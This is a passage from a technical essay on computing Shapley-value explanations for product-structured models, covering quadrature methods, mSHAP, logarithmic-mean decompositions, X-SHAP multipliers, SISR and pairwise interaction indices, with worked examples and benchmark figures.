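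The bound is loose. For the amount, the scale is 1 × 12 × 1.5 = 18 and $\Lambda$ is 0.92 + 0.33 = 1.25. With one node, the bound is about 4, but the actual error is 0.46.

The number of nodes needed depends on the total relative change, not directly on the number of features. Mohammadi and colleagues fitted each of four kinds of model to synthetic data five times and explained 20 inputs per fit. For 1,000 features and a tolerance of one millionth, the bound required a median of 4 nodes for a kernel model, 24 for a Poisson regression, 30 for naive Bayes and 43 for logistic regression. In fact, 14 nodes would have been enough for any of the inputs. When they weakened the individual effects to keep the total signal the same as features were added, the requirement for logistic regression fell from 43 to 23. Replacing the baseline of zeros with eight background rows raised it from 43 to 59.

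### Runtimes

To compare QuadraSHAP with PKeX-Shapley, Mohammadi and colleagues generated 1,000 regression samples for each number of features, fitted a kernel model to 80% of them and explained 50 of the remaining inputs. Both methods replaced absent factors with one and ran on the same processor. QuadraSHAP had a tolerance of one millionth, for which it used five or six nodes. The times are medians per explained input:

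| Features | PKeX-Shapley | QuadraSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.171 s | 0.002 s |
| 500 | 17.5 s | 0.038 s |
| 1,000 | 79.4 s | 0.055 s |
| 2,000 | over 300 s | 0.119 s |
| 5,000 | over 300 s | 0.296 s |

PKeX-Shapley is slower partly because it computes exact values, whereas QuadraSHAP approximated them in this test, with measured errors below one billionth. If QuadraSHAP's time is proportional to its number of nodes, the exact 500-node version would take roughly 5 seconds for 1,000 features, still much less than PKeX-Shapley's 79.4 seconds. The test also favored QuadraSHAP because the kernel became wider as the number of features grew, which kept the factors close to one and the node count low. A model that needs 43 nodes would take perhaps eight times as long.

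The largest test used a Cox model of survival with a type of brain tumour, trained on 383 patients with 396,065 DNA methylation measurements each. Run on a graphics processor, the test explained the predictions for five other patients against 30 training patients. The exact calculation needed 198,033 nodes and took 311 seconds per patient. With a tolerance of one millionth, 41 to 53 nodes were enough and the time fell to 0.36 seconds. Neither time includes computing the positions and weights of the nodes, which a program can store and reuse. Relaxing the tolerance to one tenth saved only another hundredth of a second.

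Sampling is the usual alternative when there are too many coalitions. On text classifiers with 5,000 features, Kernel SHAP with 1,000 samples per text had a median error of 10 to 43% of the text's largest share, depending on the data set. That is few samples for so many features, but Kernel SHAP still took 3 to 20 seconds per text. QuadraSHAP took less than one second, but it ran on a graphics processor, while Kernel SHAP ran on an ordinary one.

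### Errors outside the guarantee

The bound covers only the error from using too few nodes, not rounding error. In the Cox test, the largest difference from the exact calculation was 0.000000175 whether the tolerance was one tenth or one millionth, which suggests that most of it was rounding. The bound also doesn't cover the error from using 30 background patients to represent all patients. A different 30 may give noticeably different shares, even when both sets of shares are computed almost exactly.

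The tolerance is also absolute. If a difference of 0.1 were spread evenly over 396,065 features, each share would be about a quarter of a millionth, and an error of one millionth could reverse its sign. With that many features, it makes sense to set the tolerance relative to the smallest share to be reported.

### Trees and tensor networks

For a tree, the product for each leaf contains only the features that the tree tests on the way to that leaf, so a tree with 5,000 features and a depth of 20 needs at most ten quadrature nodes. Two other papers use the same quadrature for trees, averaging over absent features according to how many training rows took each branch. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) uses half the tree's depth as the number of nodes. In *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) found that eight nodes are enough in practice. They also extended the method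 to interactions, which need no more nodes than the shares do. For ten features, the shares need five nodes and three-way interactions need four. XGBoost, a widely used program for tree models, now includes Quadrature-TreeSHAP.

For trees, quadrature is more accurate as well as faster. Mohammadi and colleagues trained random forests on five text data sets and checked whether the shares added up to the correct total. On forests up to 100 levels deep, the standard TreeSHAP program missed the total by around a billion, and a faster variant called Linear TreeSHAP missed it by at least $10^{186}$. Quadrature was correct to about 13 decimal places. The large errors did not occur on the one data set whose forests were limited to 20 levels.

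*Tensor networks* extend the idea from products of numbers to products of tables. In the simplest kind, a tensor train, each feature contributes a matrix instead of a single factor, and multiplying the matrices gives the output. Marzouk and colleagues give an exact algorithm for tensor networks of any shape. For tensor trains, they show that with enough processors working in parallel, the time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. This result also applies to trees, tree ensembles and some recurrent networks, because they can be rewritten as tensor trains. For neural networks with weights and activations of only +1 or −1, limiting the width makes the calculation tractable, but limiting the depth does not.

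A related method, TN-SHAP, fits a tensor network to an arbitrary model and then computes the network's Shapley values exactly. As with LIME's surrogate, these values describe the original model only as well as the network fits it.

### Two models multiplied together

Insurers often predict a customer's cost with two models, one for the number of claims and one for the average cost per claim, and multiply the results. The driver's age may affect both. If both are log-link models, we can multiply age's factor in the first model by its factor in the second, do the same for every other feature, and have a single product again. Multiplying two tree ensembles instead gives a sum of products, one for every pair of leaves, and there could easily be billions of pairs.

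Matthews and Hartman (2021), in *mSHAP*, avoid this by combining the SHAP values that each model already has. Let the first model predict $\hat f$, with an average prediction of $\mu_f$ and a share of $s_j$ for feature j. For the second model, let these be $\hat g$, $\mu_g$ and $t_j$. Multiplying $\mu_f + \sum_j s_j$ by $\mu_g + \sum_j t_j$ gives a table of small products. A product that involves only one feature goes to that feature, and a product of two features' shares is split equally between them. The result simplifies to

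$$s'_j = s_j\,\frac{\mu_g + \hat g}{2} + t_j\,\frac{\mu_f + \hat f}{2}.$$

This is the two-factor Shapley formula with the two models as the factors. The method then divides each model's part among the features in proportion to their SHAP values in that model.

The mSHAP result is an approximation when the models share features. Suppose a reference customer has 0.1 expected claims of 1,000 each, for an expected cost of 100. A young driver has twice as many claims and each costs twice as much, while living in a certain region triples the number of claims. A young driver in that region then has an expected cost of 0.6 × 2,000 = 1,200, which is 1,100 above the reference. Age multiplies the expected cost by 4 and region multiplies it by 3, so the exact Shapley values are 600 for age and 500 for region. In the model for the number of claims, the Shapley values are 0.2 for age and 0.3 for region.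 In the model for the cost per claim, age accounts for the whole increase of 1,000. The mSHAP formula combines these into 0.2 × 1,500 + 1,000 × 0.35 = 650 for age and 0.3 × 1,500 = 450 for region. The total is correct, but the formula attributes 50 to age that should go to region.

Using averages instead of a reference customer also creates a leftover. The small products add up to $\hat f\hat g - \mu_f\mu_g$, but the shares should add up to $\hat f\hat g - \mu_h$, where $\mu_h$ is the average of the combined model. The leftover $\alpha = \mu_f\mu_g - \mu_h$ is zero only if the two models' predictions are uncorrelated in the training data. Matthews and Hartman tried four ways to distribute it: equally, or in proportion to $s'_j$, $|s'_j|$, or $(s'_j)^2$.

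Their simulation used three features and a dozen pairs of formulas. For each pair, they trained a tree model on each formula, combined the SHAP values with mSHAP, and compared the result with Kernel SHAP applied to the product. A score from 0 to 3 rewarded agreement on sign, size and rank:

| Leftover distributed by | Score | Same sign | Same rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| absolute value | 2.27 | 84.8% | 62.5% |
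| square | 2.21 | 81.8% | 60.8% |
| equal parts | 2.20 | 83.7% | 59.4% |
| raw value | 1.99 | 71.4% | 56.2% |

Matthews and Hartman chose the absolute value. Raw values probably do worst because positive and negative shares can nearly cancel, which makes the proportions enormous. Equal parts assign a share even to a feature that neither model uses. With 10 to 50 features, absolute values and equal parts both scored 2.13, so the choice between them matters little in that range.

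I am more worried that even the best version had the opposite sign from Kernel SHAP in about 15% of cases with three features and about 26% with 10 to 50. Matthews and Hartman note that Kernel SHAP is also an estimate, and that its agreement with TreeSHAP on a single model also falls as features are added. But with three features there are only eight coalitions to evaluate, so I don't expect Kernel SHAP to cause most of the disagreement there. Most of the 2,520 scenarios also differ only in the settings of the score, so they are less varied than they sound.

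mSHAP's advantage is speed. With 45 features, it took 0.00175 seconds per policy, compared with 2.268 seconds for Kernel SHAP. At those rates, five million policies would take under three hours instead of 131 days.

### Choosing a method

| Model | Method |
|---|---|
| Any model with up to about 15 features | List all the coalitions, at most 32,768 of them |
| One product or a few, with up to a few hundred features | Sun and Sundararajan's recursion, which takes only a few lines of code |
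| Thousands of features, or many products | QuadraSHAP with a tolerance suited to the smallest share of interest |
| Tree ensemble | A quadrature-based tree method, especially for deep trees |
| Two log-link models multiplied | Multiply each feature's two factors, then treat the result as one product |
| Two tree ensembles multiplied | mSHAP for a first look at many cases, Kernel SHAP for the cases that matter |
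| No known product structure | Kernel SHAP or another sampling method, run at least twice |

Adding up the shares is a quick check on any method, and it would have exposed the failures on deep trees. It can't detect an error in mSHAP, whose shares always have the right total, or in Kernel SHAP, which forces its coefficients to add up. For those two, a better check is to pick a few cases, fix all but the ten or so features with the largest shares at their actual values, and compare the method's shares on that smaller problem with those computed from every coalition.

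## Dividing ratios instead of amounts

The 86 has joint parts because we measured the change in spending by subtraction. By division, spending rose 22.5-fold, and 22.5 = 1.25 × 12 × 1.5. The amount grew by a quarter, the price twelvefold and the exchange rate by half. Each feature multiplies spending by the same number whether it joins first or last, so there is no joint part to share. Logarithms turn these multipliers into the terms of a sum:

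$$\ln 22.5 = \ln 1.25 + \ln 12 + \ln 1.5 = 0.22 + 2.48 + 0.41 = 3.11.$$

A feature's *log share* is its own logarithm as a percentage of the total.

| | Multiplier | Log share | Shapley share of the 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 1.25 | 7.2% | 10.0% |
| Price | 12 | 79.8% | 72.5% |
| Exchange rate | 1.5 | 13.0% | 17.5% |

The log shares can be read as shares of doublings. Spending doubled about 4.5 times, and the price accounts for 3.6 of those doublings. This is useful to someone who thinks in growth rates or compares a small firm with a large one. It is less useful for setting a bonus, because 79.8% of the doublings is not 79.8% of the money. The last doubling, from 45 to 90, added more spending than all the earlier ones together.

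Multipliers have two advantages over amounts. First, a feature's multiplier does not depend on the other features' baselines. When the baseline for the amount changed from 4 to 1, the price's Shapley share fell by 19.25, but its multiplier stayed at 12. Second, multipliers for successive periods can be multiplied together. If the price tripled in one quarter and quadrupled in the next, its multiplier for the half-year is 12, whatever the other features did in between. Its Shapley shares for the two quarters need not add up to its share for the half-year.

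### Turning log shares into amounts

To express log shares in money, we can apply the percentages to the 86. This gives 6.16 to the amount, 68.64 to the price and 11.20 to the exchange rate. The usual formula multiplies each logarithm by the *logarithmic mean* of the two outputs:

$$L(90, 4) = \frac{90 - 4}{\ln(90/4)} = 27.62.$$

The logarithmic mean is the average level of spending if spending had grown from 4 to 90 at a constant percentage rate. At any moment, a 1% rise in a factor adds 1% of current spending, so a feature's share is its factor's total logarithmic growth times that average level.

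For a sum of products, we take a separate logarithmic mean for each product and add up the shares. For the advertiser with search and content ads, Shapley values split the $299 increase almost equally, with $150.50 for cost per click and $148.50 for clicks. The logarithmic mean gives more to clicks, $172.97 compared with $126.03 for cost per click, because clicks on content ads rose a hundredfold while their cost per click only doubled.

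Energy economists call this method LMDI, for logarithmic mean Divisia index, and use it to explain changes in energy use and emissions. *The LMDI approach to decomposition analysis* (2005), a guide for practitioners, cites a 2004 comparison that found it the preferred method. According to *Decomposition analysis* (de Boer and Rodrigues, 2019), Montgomery published the logarithmic formula in 1929 in work on price statistics. Bennet published the Shapley split, which divides the corner equally, in 1920 to measure changes in the cost of living, 33 years before Shapley's paper.

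### What the logarithmic mean gives up

In the purchase with two factors, the logarithmic mean gives 4.61 to the amount and 51.39 to the price. Each feature still gets its own strip, but the price now gets about two thirds of the corner. This may satisfy people who object to an equal split because the price rose so much more than the amount.

The uniqueness theorem for amounts implies that any such method must break one of the theorem's axioms. Applied term by term, the logarithmic mean satisfies additivity, dummy and anonymity, and it never gives a negative share to a feature that rose and could only have increased the output. Changing a variable's units doesn't change the shares, because the ratio of new to old is the same for a price in dollars as for one in cents. But moving a variable's zero point can change them, which breaks the other half of affine scale invariance.

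Suppose the supplier charges a fixed base price of 0.5 plus a markup, and the firm records only the markup, which rose from 0.5 to 11.5. Spending is now a sum of two products, one for the base price and one for the markup. Dividing each product by log shares and adding the results gives 5.62 to the amount, 70.18 to the price and 10.20 to the exchange rate, even though the firm bought the same goods for the same money as before. The Shapley values are still 8.58, 62.33 and 15.08. An analyst could get the old log shares back by treating base price plus markup as a single factor, but then dividing total spending would give a different answer from dividing its two parts, so the method would no longer be additive.

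The logarithmic mean can also attribute a smaller saving to a larger price cut. Suppose a firm's use of a service grows from 1 unit to 1,000 while the price per unit falls from 1 to 0.1. The saving attributed to the lower price is 49.5, but it would have been 60.4 if the price had fallen only to 0.2. The Shapley values are 450.45 and 400.40, so the larger cut gets the larger saving. De Boer and Rodrigues list this failure of monotonicity but cite an argument that it is unlikely to matter in practice. That is probably true of most national accounts, where factors change by a few percent, but less so of computing costs.

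De Boer and Rodrigues also compare the two splits on real data. They divide the change in carbon dioxide emissions of 60 sectors of the Dutch economy between 2004 and 2005 among five factors. The largest difference among the five biggest emitters is in electricity and gas supply, whose emissions fell by 1,462 million kg:

| Factor | Shapley | Logarithmic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions per unit of output | −5,314 | −5,253 |
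| Production techniques | 3,662 | 3,492 |
| Mix of products in final demand | −912 | −821 |
| Structure of demand | 17 | 18 |
| Size of the economy | 1,115 | 1,102 |

In the other four sectors, no factor's share differs by more than 5 million kg. (The published Shapley column adds up to −1,432 rather than −1,462, so some of the difference in the table may be an error.) De Boer and Rodrigues conclude that the methods give the same results, and recommend the logarithmic one because it is easier to program. The first conclusion depends on the data, because the methods differ only in how they divide the joint part, which is small when factors change little. No factor in these five sectors changed its sector's emissions by more than about 10%. In the purchase, by contrast, the price's share differs by 6.31 out of 86. Ease of programming is a weak reason to prefer logarithms for a known product,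 because Sun and Sundararajan's recursion is also short.

### Zeros, negative factors and averages

A logarithm exists only for positive numbers. If a baseline of zero represents an absent feature, the feature's multiplier is infinite. De Boer and Rodrigues replace zeros with $10^{-14}$, which works but converges slowly. For example, if the supplier's base price is 1, the markup rises from 0 to 11, and the part of the bill due to the markup rises from 0 to 82.5. The price's share of this part approaches the full 82.5 as the replacement for zero shrinks, but at $10^{-14}$ the other two features together still get 1.47.

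Changes of sign are a worse problem, because a negative multiplier has no logarithm. The firm that used to lose 6 on each unit and now earns 2, for example, has a multiplier of −1/3 for its margin. De Boer and Rodrigues mention a workaround but find it so cumbersome that they advise against logarithmic methods for such data. Their own data had this problem, since changes in stocks can be positive or negative. They had to spread the stock changes over other entries before they could use logarithms, while the Shapley split worked on the original figures.

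Background data cause a different difficulty, because the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms. The records combine amounts of 2 and 6 with prices of 0.5 and 1.5 in all four ways, giving spending of 1, 3, 3 and 9. The ordinary mean is 4, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives the geometric mean, which is 3. This quarter's 90 is 22.5 times the ordinary mean and 30 times the geometric mean. The amount's multiplier is 1.25 with the first baseline and 1.44 with the second.

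Averaging the logarithms keeps a product free of joint parts, even when the features are correlated. Joint parts can return if we average the outputs before taking logarithms. Suppose the firm always bought either 6 units at 0.5 or 2 units at 1.5, so that average spending was 3. Buying 5 units multiplies average spending by 1.67 if the amount joins first, but by 1.25 if the price has already joined.

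However, the geometric mean is an awkward baseline for money. A firm that budgets 3 per quarter will run short if it spends 4 on average. Likewise, an insurer's premiums have to cover average claims, and the geometric mean is lower than the average unless all the values are equal. A single output of zero in the background data also makes the geometric mean zero.

### A multiplier for each feature

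Most models are not single products, so their logarithms still have joint parts. We can divide these with Shapley values too. Apply the Shapley formula to the logarithm of the output, then convert each share back into a multiplier:

$$\psi_i = \exp\Bigl(\sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\bigl[\ln v(S\cup\{i\}) - \ln v(S)\bigr]\Bigr).$$

The multiplier $\psi_i$ is the geometric average, over all orders in which the features can be added, of the ratio by which adding feature $i$ changes the output. The product of the baseline output and all the multipliers equals the actual output.

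For example, if the purchase with two factors also has a fixed delivery fee of 10, the bill rises from 14 to 70. The amount multiplies the bill by 15/14 = 1.071 if it changes first and by 70/58 = 1.207 if it changes second, so its multiplier is the geometric average, 1.137. The same calculation gives 4.397 for the price, and 1.137 × 4.397 = 5, which is 70/14.

Ortmann (2013), in *A cooperative value in a multiplicative model*, studied this way of dividing for games in which every coalition's worth is a positive multiple of a standard base. *X-SHAP* (Bouneder, Léo and Lachapelle, 2020) applied his results to machine learning. It states that this is the only method whose multipliers give the right product and *preserve ratios*, which means that removing feature 2 from the game changes feature 1's multiplier by the same ratio as removing feature 1 changes feature 2's. In the example, removing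 either feature reduces the other's multiplier by a factor of 1.061: the amount's falls from 1.137 to 1.071 without the price, and the price's falls from 4.397 to 4.143 without the amount.

The proof takes logarithms, which turns preserving ratios into preserving differences. Shapley values are the only shares that preserve differences and add up to the total. The theorem therefore shows which multipliers to use if we want multipliers, but it is not a reason to prefer them to amounts. The formula predates Shapley's work. De Boer and Rodrigues trace it to Siegel, who extended a price index to any number of factors in 1945.

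*The proportional value for positive cooperative games* (Ortmann, 2000) describes a value that must also preserve ratios, but its shares add up to the total instead of multiplying to it. For two players, this proportional value divides the total in proportion to what each could achieve alone. Without the delivery fee, the strips of the purchase are 1 and 44, so the proportional value would give 1.24 of the 56 to the amount and 54.76 to the price.

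X-SHAP applies Kernel SHAP to the logarithms of the model's outputs. For each coalition, it fills in the absent features from background rows, takes the geometric mean of the outputs and divides it by the geometric mean for the background. A weighted regression on the logarithms of these ratios then gives the logarithms of the multipliers. For a log-link regression with independent features, each multiplier is $\exp(\beta_j(x_j - \bar{x}_j))$, where $\beta_j$ is the feature's coefficient and $\bar{x}_j$ its mean. Actuaries with such a model can calculate the multipliers from this formula, so X-SHAP is more useful when they switch to a less transparent model.

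Bouneder and colleagues trained random forests and gradient-boosted trees on three data sets: 506 housing areas in Boston, 442 diabetes patients and 8,161 motor insurance records. One Boston prediction was 0.91 times the baseline, with multipliers of 0.91 for the percentage of lower-status residents and 1.02 for the age of the housing. On all three data sets, the product of the multipliers was correct up to rounding error. The estimates became stable after about 500 coalitions, which is less impressive for the diabetes data, where the ten features form only 1,024 coalitions. The ranking of features in the diabetes forest matched Kernel SHAP's except for two inversions.

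In these tests, the program worked and mostly identified the same important features as the additive version. The tests do not show whether actuaries or doctors understand multipliers better, which is the main reason to want them. Anyone with a SHAP program can already compute multipliers by explaining the logarithm of a positive output and exponentiating the shares.

### Learning the scale from data

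If neither amounts nor logarithms make the output additive, some other transformation might. *Sparse Isotonic Shapley Regression*, or SISR, which She proposed in December 2025, searches for one. It explains a model as a whole, so the worth of a coalition is usually a measure of how well the model predicts with only those features. Measured from the empty coalition, these worths should satisfy

$$T\bigl(v(S)\bigr) \approx \sum_{j \in S} \gamma_j,$$

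where T is any increasing function with T(0) = 0 and $\gamma_j$ is the feature's share on the transformed scale. The user sets a maximum number of nonzero shares, and the squares of the shares must add up to 1, since otherwise setting everything to zero would fit perfectly.

The algorithm alternates between two steps. With T fixed, it adjusts the shares to reduce the squared error, weighted as in Kernel SHAP, and keeps only the largest shares. With the shares fixed, it finds the increasing function T that fits best. If the worths come from a product and are measured as the proportional increase over the baseline, the right function is T(x) = ln(1 + x), which gives log shares again.

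She argues that a transformation is needed because Shapley values assume roughly additive worths, a premise already questioned in connection with Kernel SHAP. Least-squares regression can be used without assuming that each worth is a sum plus independent, normally distributed noise, although statisticians usually justify it that way. The mean of a list of numbers also minimises squared error, and computing it doesn't require assuming a normal distribution. A known formula has no noise, so the coalition with only the price is worth exactly 48.

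A weaker version of the premise is sound. Shapley values depend on the scale of the worths, and many measures of a model's performance have no natural scale. For example, there is no obvious reason to divide the average squared error rather than its square root. A method that does not depend on this choice would be useful for such measures.

In SISR's simulations with ten features, the learned function closely matched the true one for six shapes, including a logarithm and a fifth root. In another simulation, where only three features mattered, SISR found all three even among 25 features when there was little noise, but only 62% of them at the highest noise level. The paper also shows that correlated or irrelevant features can make the learned function sharply curved when the worth is R², even for data from a linear model.

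On real data, She compared two measures of performance for each of three models, which predicted Boston house prices, bank credit risk and diabetes. The ordinary Shapley values changed considerably from one measure to the other. For house prices, distance to employment centres went from a minor feature to a leading one, and several features' shares became negative. SISR's shares stayed nearly the same. However, in each case the second measure is an increasing function of the first, such as the exponential of the negative error. SISR is designed to find an increasing function that undoes this kind of change, so its stability shows that it works as designed but doesn't show that its shares are right.

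In the prostate cancer example, ordinary Shapley values rank seminal vesicle invasion third among the features, with over 10% of the total, while SISR gives it almost nothing. The evidence offered for SISR's result is that standard methods for selecting variables also drop this feature. But those methods test whether a feature adds anything once the others are known. Shapley values also credit what it predicts when some of the others are absent, so they may disagree with the selection methods without either being wrong.

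A more basic limit is that very different shares can fit the same outputs perfectly. In the purchase example, the eight outputs in increasing order are 4, 5, 6, 7.5, 48, 60, 72 and 90. Since T can be any increasing function, shares fit perfectly whenever their sums put the coalitions in this order. That only requires the exchange rate's share to exceed the amount's, and the price's share to exceed the two combined. Shares of 7.2% for the amount, 79.8% for the price and 13.0% for the exchange rate fit perfectly, but so do 1%, 97% and 2%. More features usually add more constraints, but not always. In the simulations with six shapes, each feature's true share was twice the previous one's, and shares that triple each time would produce the same order. The close match there is probably partly due to the algorithm's starting point.

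Some joint effects also remain under every transformation. In a logical AND, each feature alone produces the same output as no features, so any additive scale has to give both features zero, even though the two together change the output.

### Probability, odds or log-odds

Classifiers make the choice of scale unavoidable. Suppose a spam filter gives a typical message a 20% chance of being spam, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. In a naive Bayes classifier or a logistic regression, each word multiplies the odds. Let one word multiply them by 4 and another by 16:

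| | Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither word | 20% | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| First word only | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| Second word only | 80% | 4 | 1.39 |
| Both words | 94.1% | 16 | 2.77 |
| Joint part | −15.9 points | 11.25 | 0 |
| First word's Shapley share | 29.8% | 40.5% | 33.3% |

The words partly duplicate each other on the probability scale, reinforce each other on the odds scale and have separate effects on the log-odds scale. Whether two features interact therefore depends partly on the scale, and anyone who claims that they do should say which scale they are using.

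Log-odds are the easiest to divide because they are a plain sum, which needs no Shapley calculation. Mohammadi and colleagues note that they are also the common choice for explaining classifiers. The odds are a product, and exact Shapley values for a product can be computed quickly. The probability is neither a sum nor a product. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a proof by Van den Broeck and others that computing exact Shapley values for the probability is #P-hard in general, even when all the features are independent. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check, so a fast exact method for every case is very unlikely.

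One shortcut is to apply the log-odds percentages to the change in probability, as the logarithmic mean does for amounts. This divides the 74.1 points into 24.7 and 49.4, while the exact Shapley values are 22.1 and 52.1. The shares add up to the correct total, but in other models each share could be off by more than a few points.

When the baseline is an average, it also depends on the scale. Take two background messages, one with a 1% chance of being spam and one with a 50% chance. Their average probability is 25.5%, but their average log-odds correspond to a probability of 9.1%, and their average odds correspond to 33.6%. An explanation in log-odds might therefore show that a message with a 15% chance of being spam is more suspicious than the baseline, while an explanation in probabilities shows that it is less suspicious.

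Someone deciding whether to delete a message, grant a loan or order a medical test usually needs the probability, because the expected harm from a mistake is proportional to it. But strong evidence barely changes a probability that is already close to 100%. In the example, a third word that multiplies the odds by 100 would raise the probability only from 94.1% to 99.9%. Log-odds measure the strength of the evidence, so they are better for checking what a classifier has learned. Odds are harder to recommend for people to read, because they grow without limit as the classifier becomes more certain, and a few very confident predictions can then dominate any average of the shares.

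## Checking what one number per feature leaves out

One number per feature describes a single product completely on a logarithmic scale, because the product has no joint part there. But on the original scale, each feature's share combines its own part with its portion of every joint part, so two features with the same share can behave very differently.

### The equal-split objection

Kumar and colleagues give an example in which Shapley values provide almost no information about a product. Suppose a model multiplies d independent features that each have a mean of zero, as centered features do. Averaging over a feature then has the same effect as setting it to a baseline of zero, so each feature gets f(x)/d, whatever its own value.

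At x = (0.1, 2, 5), for example, the output is 1 and each share is 1/3. Other methods give equal numbers too:

| | $x_1 = 0.1$ | $x_2 = 2$ | $x_3 = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Linear surrogate with q = 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Gradient × input | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Derivative | 10 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Only the derivatives differ, with a small increase in $x_1$ raising the output 50 times as much as the same increase in $x_3$. The shares can also hide whether increasing a feature raises or lowers the output. At (−0.1, −2, 5), the output is still 1 and every share is still 1/3, but increasing $x_1$ or $x_2$ now lowers the output.

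Kumar and colleagues compare this with splitting the output equally among the features, which would be allowed if the additivity axiom were dropped. For the linear model $10x_1 + x_2$ at (1, 1), with means of zero, the Shapley values are 10 and 1, while the equal split gives each feature 5.5, a poor description of both. They conclude that Shapley values are as uninformative for non-additive models as the equal split is for linear ones, at least for someone who wants to know which changes would move the prediction most.

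The conclusion is right for that purpose, but the table shows that the problem isn't specific to Shapley values. With a baseline of zero, the surrogate's coefficients all equal q² times the output. Derivatives avoid the equal split but depend on units. If someone records $x_1$ in hundredths, its value becomes 10 and its derivative falls from 10 to 0.1, which takes it from the highest of the three to the lowest.

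The result also requires the *factors* to have a mean of zero, which is less common than for features. A log-link regression on centred features still multiplies exponentials, which are always positive and so cannot have a mean of zero. The equal split is more likely to appear in the product terms that analysts add to a regression. The SHAP documentation includes an example with the model $2x_0 - 3x_1 + 2x_1x_2$, whose features are each −0.5 or 0.5. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 0.5, the product term adds 0.5 to the output, and each of the two features gets half of that, 0.25.

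### When equal shares are a good answer

One can defend the equal split because each factor was equally necessary. The output at (0.1, 2, 5) is 1, while the average output is 0, and replacing any one of the three values with its mean would bring the output back to 0.

Equal shares are enough for dividing credit among contributors who were all indispensable, such as three suppliers whose parts a machine needs, and for showing whether a feature played any role in the output. They are not enough for choosing what to change. Adding 0.1 to $x_1$ doubles the output, while adding 0.1 to $x_3$ raises it by 2%, which we can find out by running the model with each change. Equal shares also don't show which value was unusual. If all three features have a standard deviation of 1, 0.1 is ordinary and 5 is extreme, but (5, 0.1, 2) would get the same explanation as (0.1, 2, 5).

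### How additive is the product?

For independent factors, a short calculation shows how far a product is from a sum over a whole data set. Write each factor as its mean times $1 + z_j$, so that $z_j$ has a mean of zero. Its standard deviation is $c_j$, the factor's *coefficient of variation*, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean. For three factors, the output divided by its mean is

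$$(1+z_1)(1+z_2)(1+z_3) = 1 + z_1 + z_2 + z_3 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_3 + z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_3.$$

Because the factors are independent, these terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up. The variance of $z_1$ is $c_1^2$, that of $z_1z_2$ is $c_1^2c_2^2$, and so on. The terms with a single letter therefore account for this proportion of the total variance:

$$\frac{\sum_j c_j^2}{\prod_j (1 + c_j^2) - 1}.$$

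| Coefficient of variation of each factor | 2 factors | 3 factors | 10 factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98% | 96% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 79% | 30% |
| 1 | 67% | 43% | 1% |

A tariff factor that is either 0.8 or 1.2 with equal probability has a coefficient of 0.2. A feature that is either 0 or 1 with equal probability has a coefficient of 1, so the last row also describes a logical AND of such features. As the means approach zero, the coefficients grow without limit and the additive proportion shrinks to zero, which is the case Kumar and colleagues describe.

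Even when the additive parts account for a high percentage of the variance, the joint parts can matter for individual outputs, because variance is measured in squares. If three factors with a coefficient of variation of 0.2 are all one standard deviation above their means, the joint parts make up 18% of the difference from the average output, although they account for only 4% of the variance. There is no natural cut-off, but if the additive parts account for less than about 90% of the variance, it seems unwise to report shares without saying something about the joint parts.

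The test also describes ordinary cases and can fail badly for an unusual one. In the firm's past records, where amounts are 2 or 6 and prices are 0.5 or 1.5, single features account for 89% of the variance in spending. This quarter, the joint parts are 45% of the increase, because the price is 12, which is 22 standard deviations above the past mean. A better check for an individual case is to change each feature on its own from the baseline and compare the sum of these effects with the whole difference. Here the sum is 47 and the whole difference is 86. This check takes one model run per feature, plus one for the baseline and one for the actual values.

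The formula does not apply if the features are correlated or the model is a sum of several products. In those cases, one can shuffle each feature's values separately, run the model on the shuffled rows and fit a flexible additive model to the outputs. The additive model's R² estimates the same proportion, but for inputs without the correlations.

### Adding pairs to the list

When the joint parts are large, the most direct remedy is to report some of them. With three features, one can list all seven parts of the difference. With 20 features, there are more than a million parts but only 190 pairs, so most methods stop at pairs and distribute the parts that involve three or more features among the smaller ones.

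SHAP's interaction values do this with the Shapley interaction index. The joint effect of price and exchange rate is 22 when the amount is 4 and 27.5 when the amount is 5, so their interaction is the average, 24.75. SHAP returns a square table that splits each pair's interaction equally between the pair's two cells. The diagonal holds the rest of each feature's Shapley value, so the table adds up to the difference.

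The *Shapley-Taylor* index leaves the single effects as they are and adds the larger joint parts to the pairs. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, extend the regression behind Kernel SHAP instead. Their surrogate has a coefficient for every pair as well as every feature, and still has to reproduce the baseline output and the actual output exactly. For the purchase, the three methods give:

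| | All parts | Shapley-Taylor | SHAP interactions or Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| amount | 1 | 1 | 0.08 |
| price | 44 | 44 | 43.08 |
| exchange rate | 2 | 2 | 1.08 |
| amount and price | 11 | 12.83 | 13.75 |
| amount and exchange rate | 0.5 | 2.33 | 3.25 |
| price and exchange rate | 22 | 23.83 | 24.75 |
| all three | 5.5 | | |
| total | 86 | 86 | 86 |

Adding terms for pairs of features, with the Faith-Shap coefficients, reduces the surrogate's error to 0.92 on each of the six intermediate coalitions, compared with 7.6 to 20.2 for Kernel SHAP.

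SHAP's interactions and Faith-Shap agree here because there are only three features. In a logical AND of ten features, SHAP's table gives each pair 0.111 and each feature −0.4, while Faith-Shap gives 0.055 and −0.145. The negative numbers offset pair values that add up to too much, but a negative number is hard to explain for a feature that does nothing by itself. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 0.022 and each feature 0.

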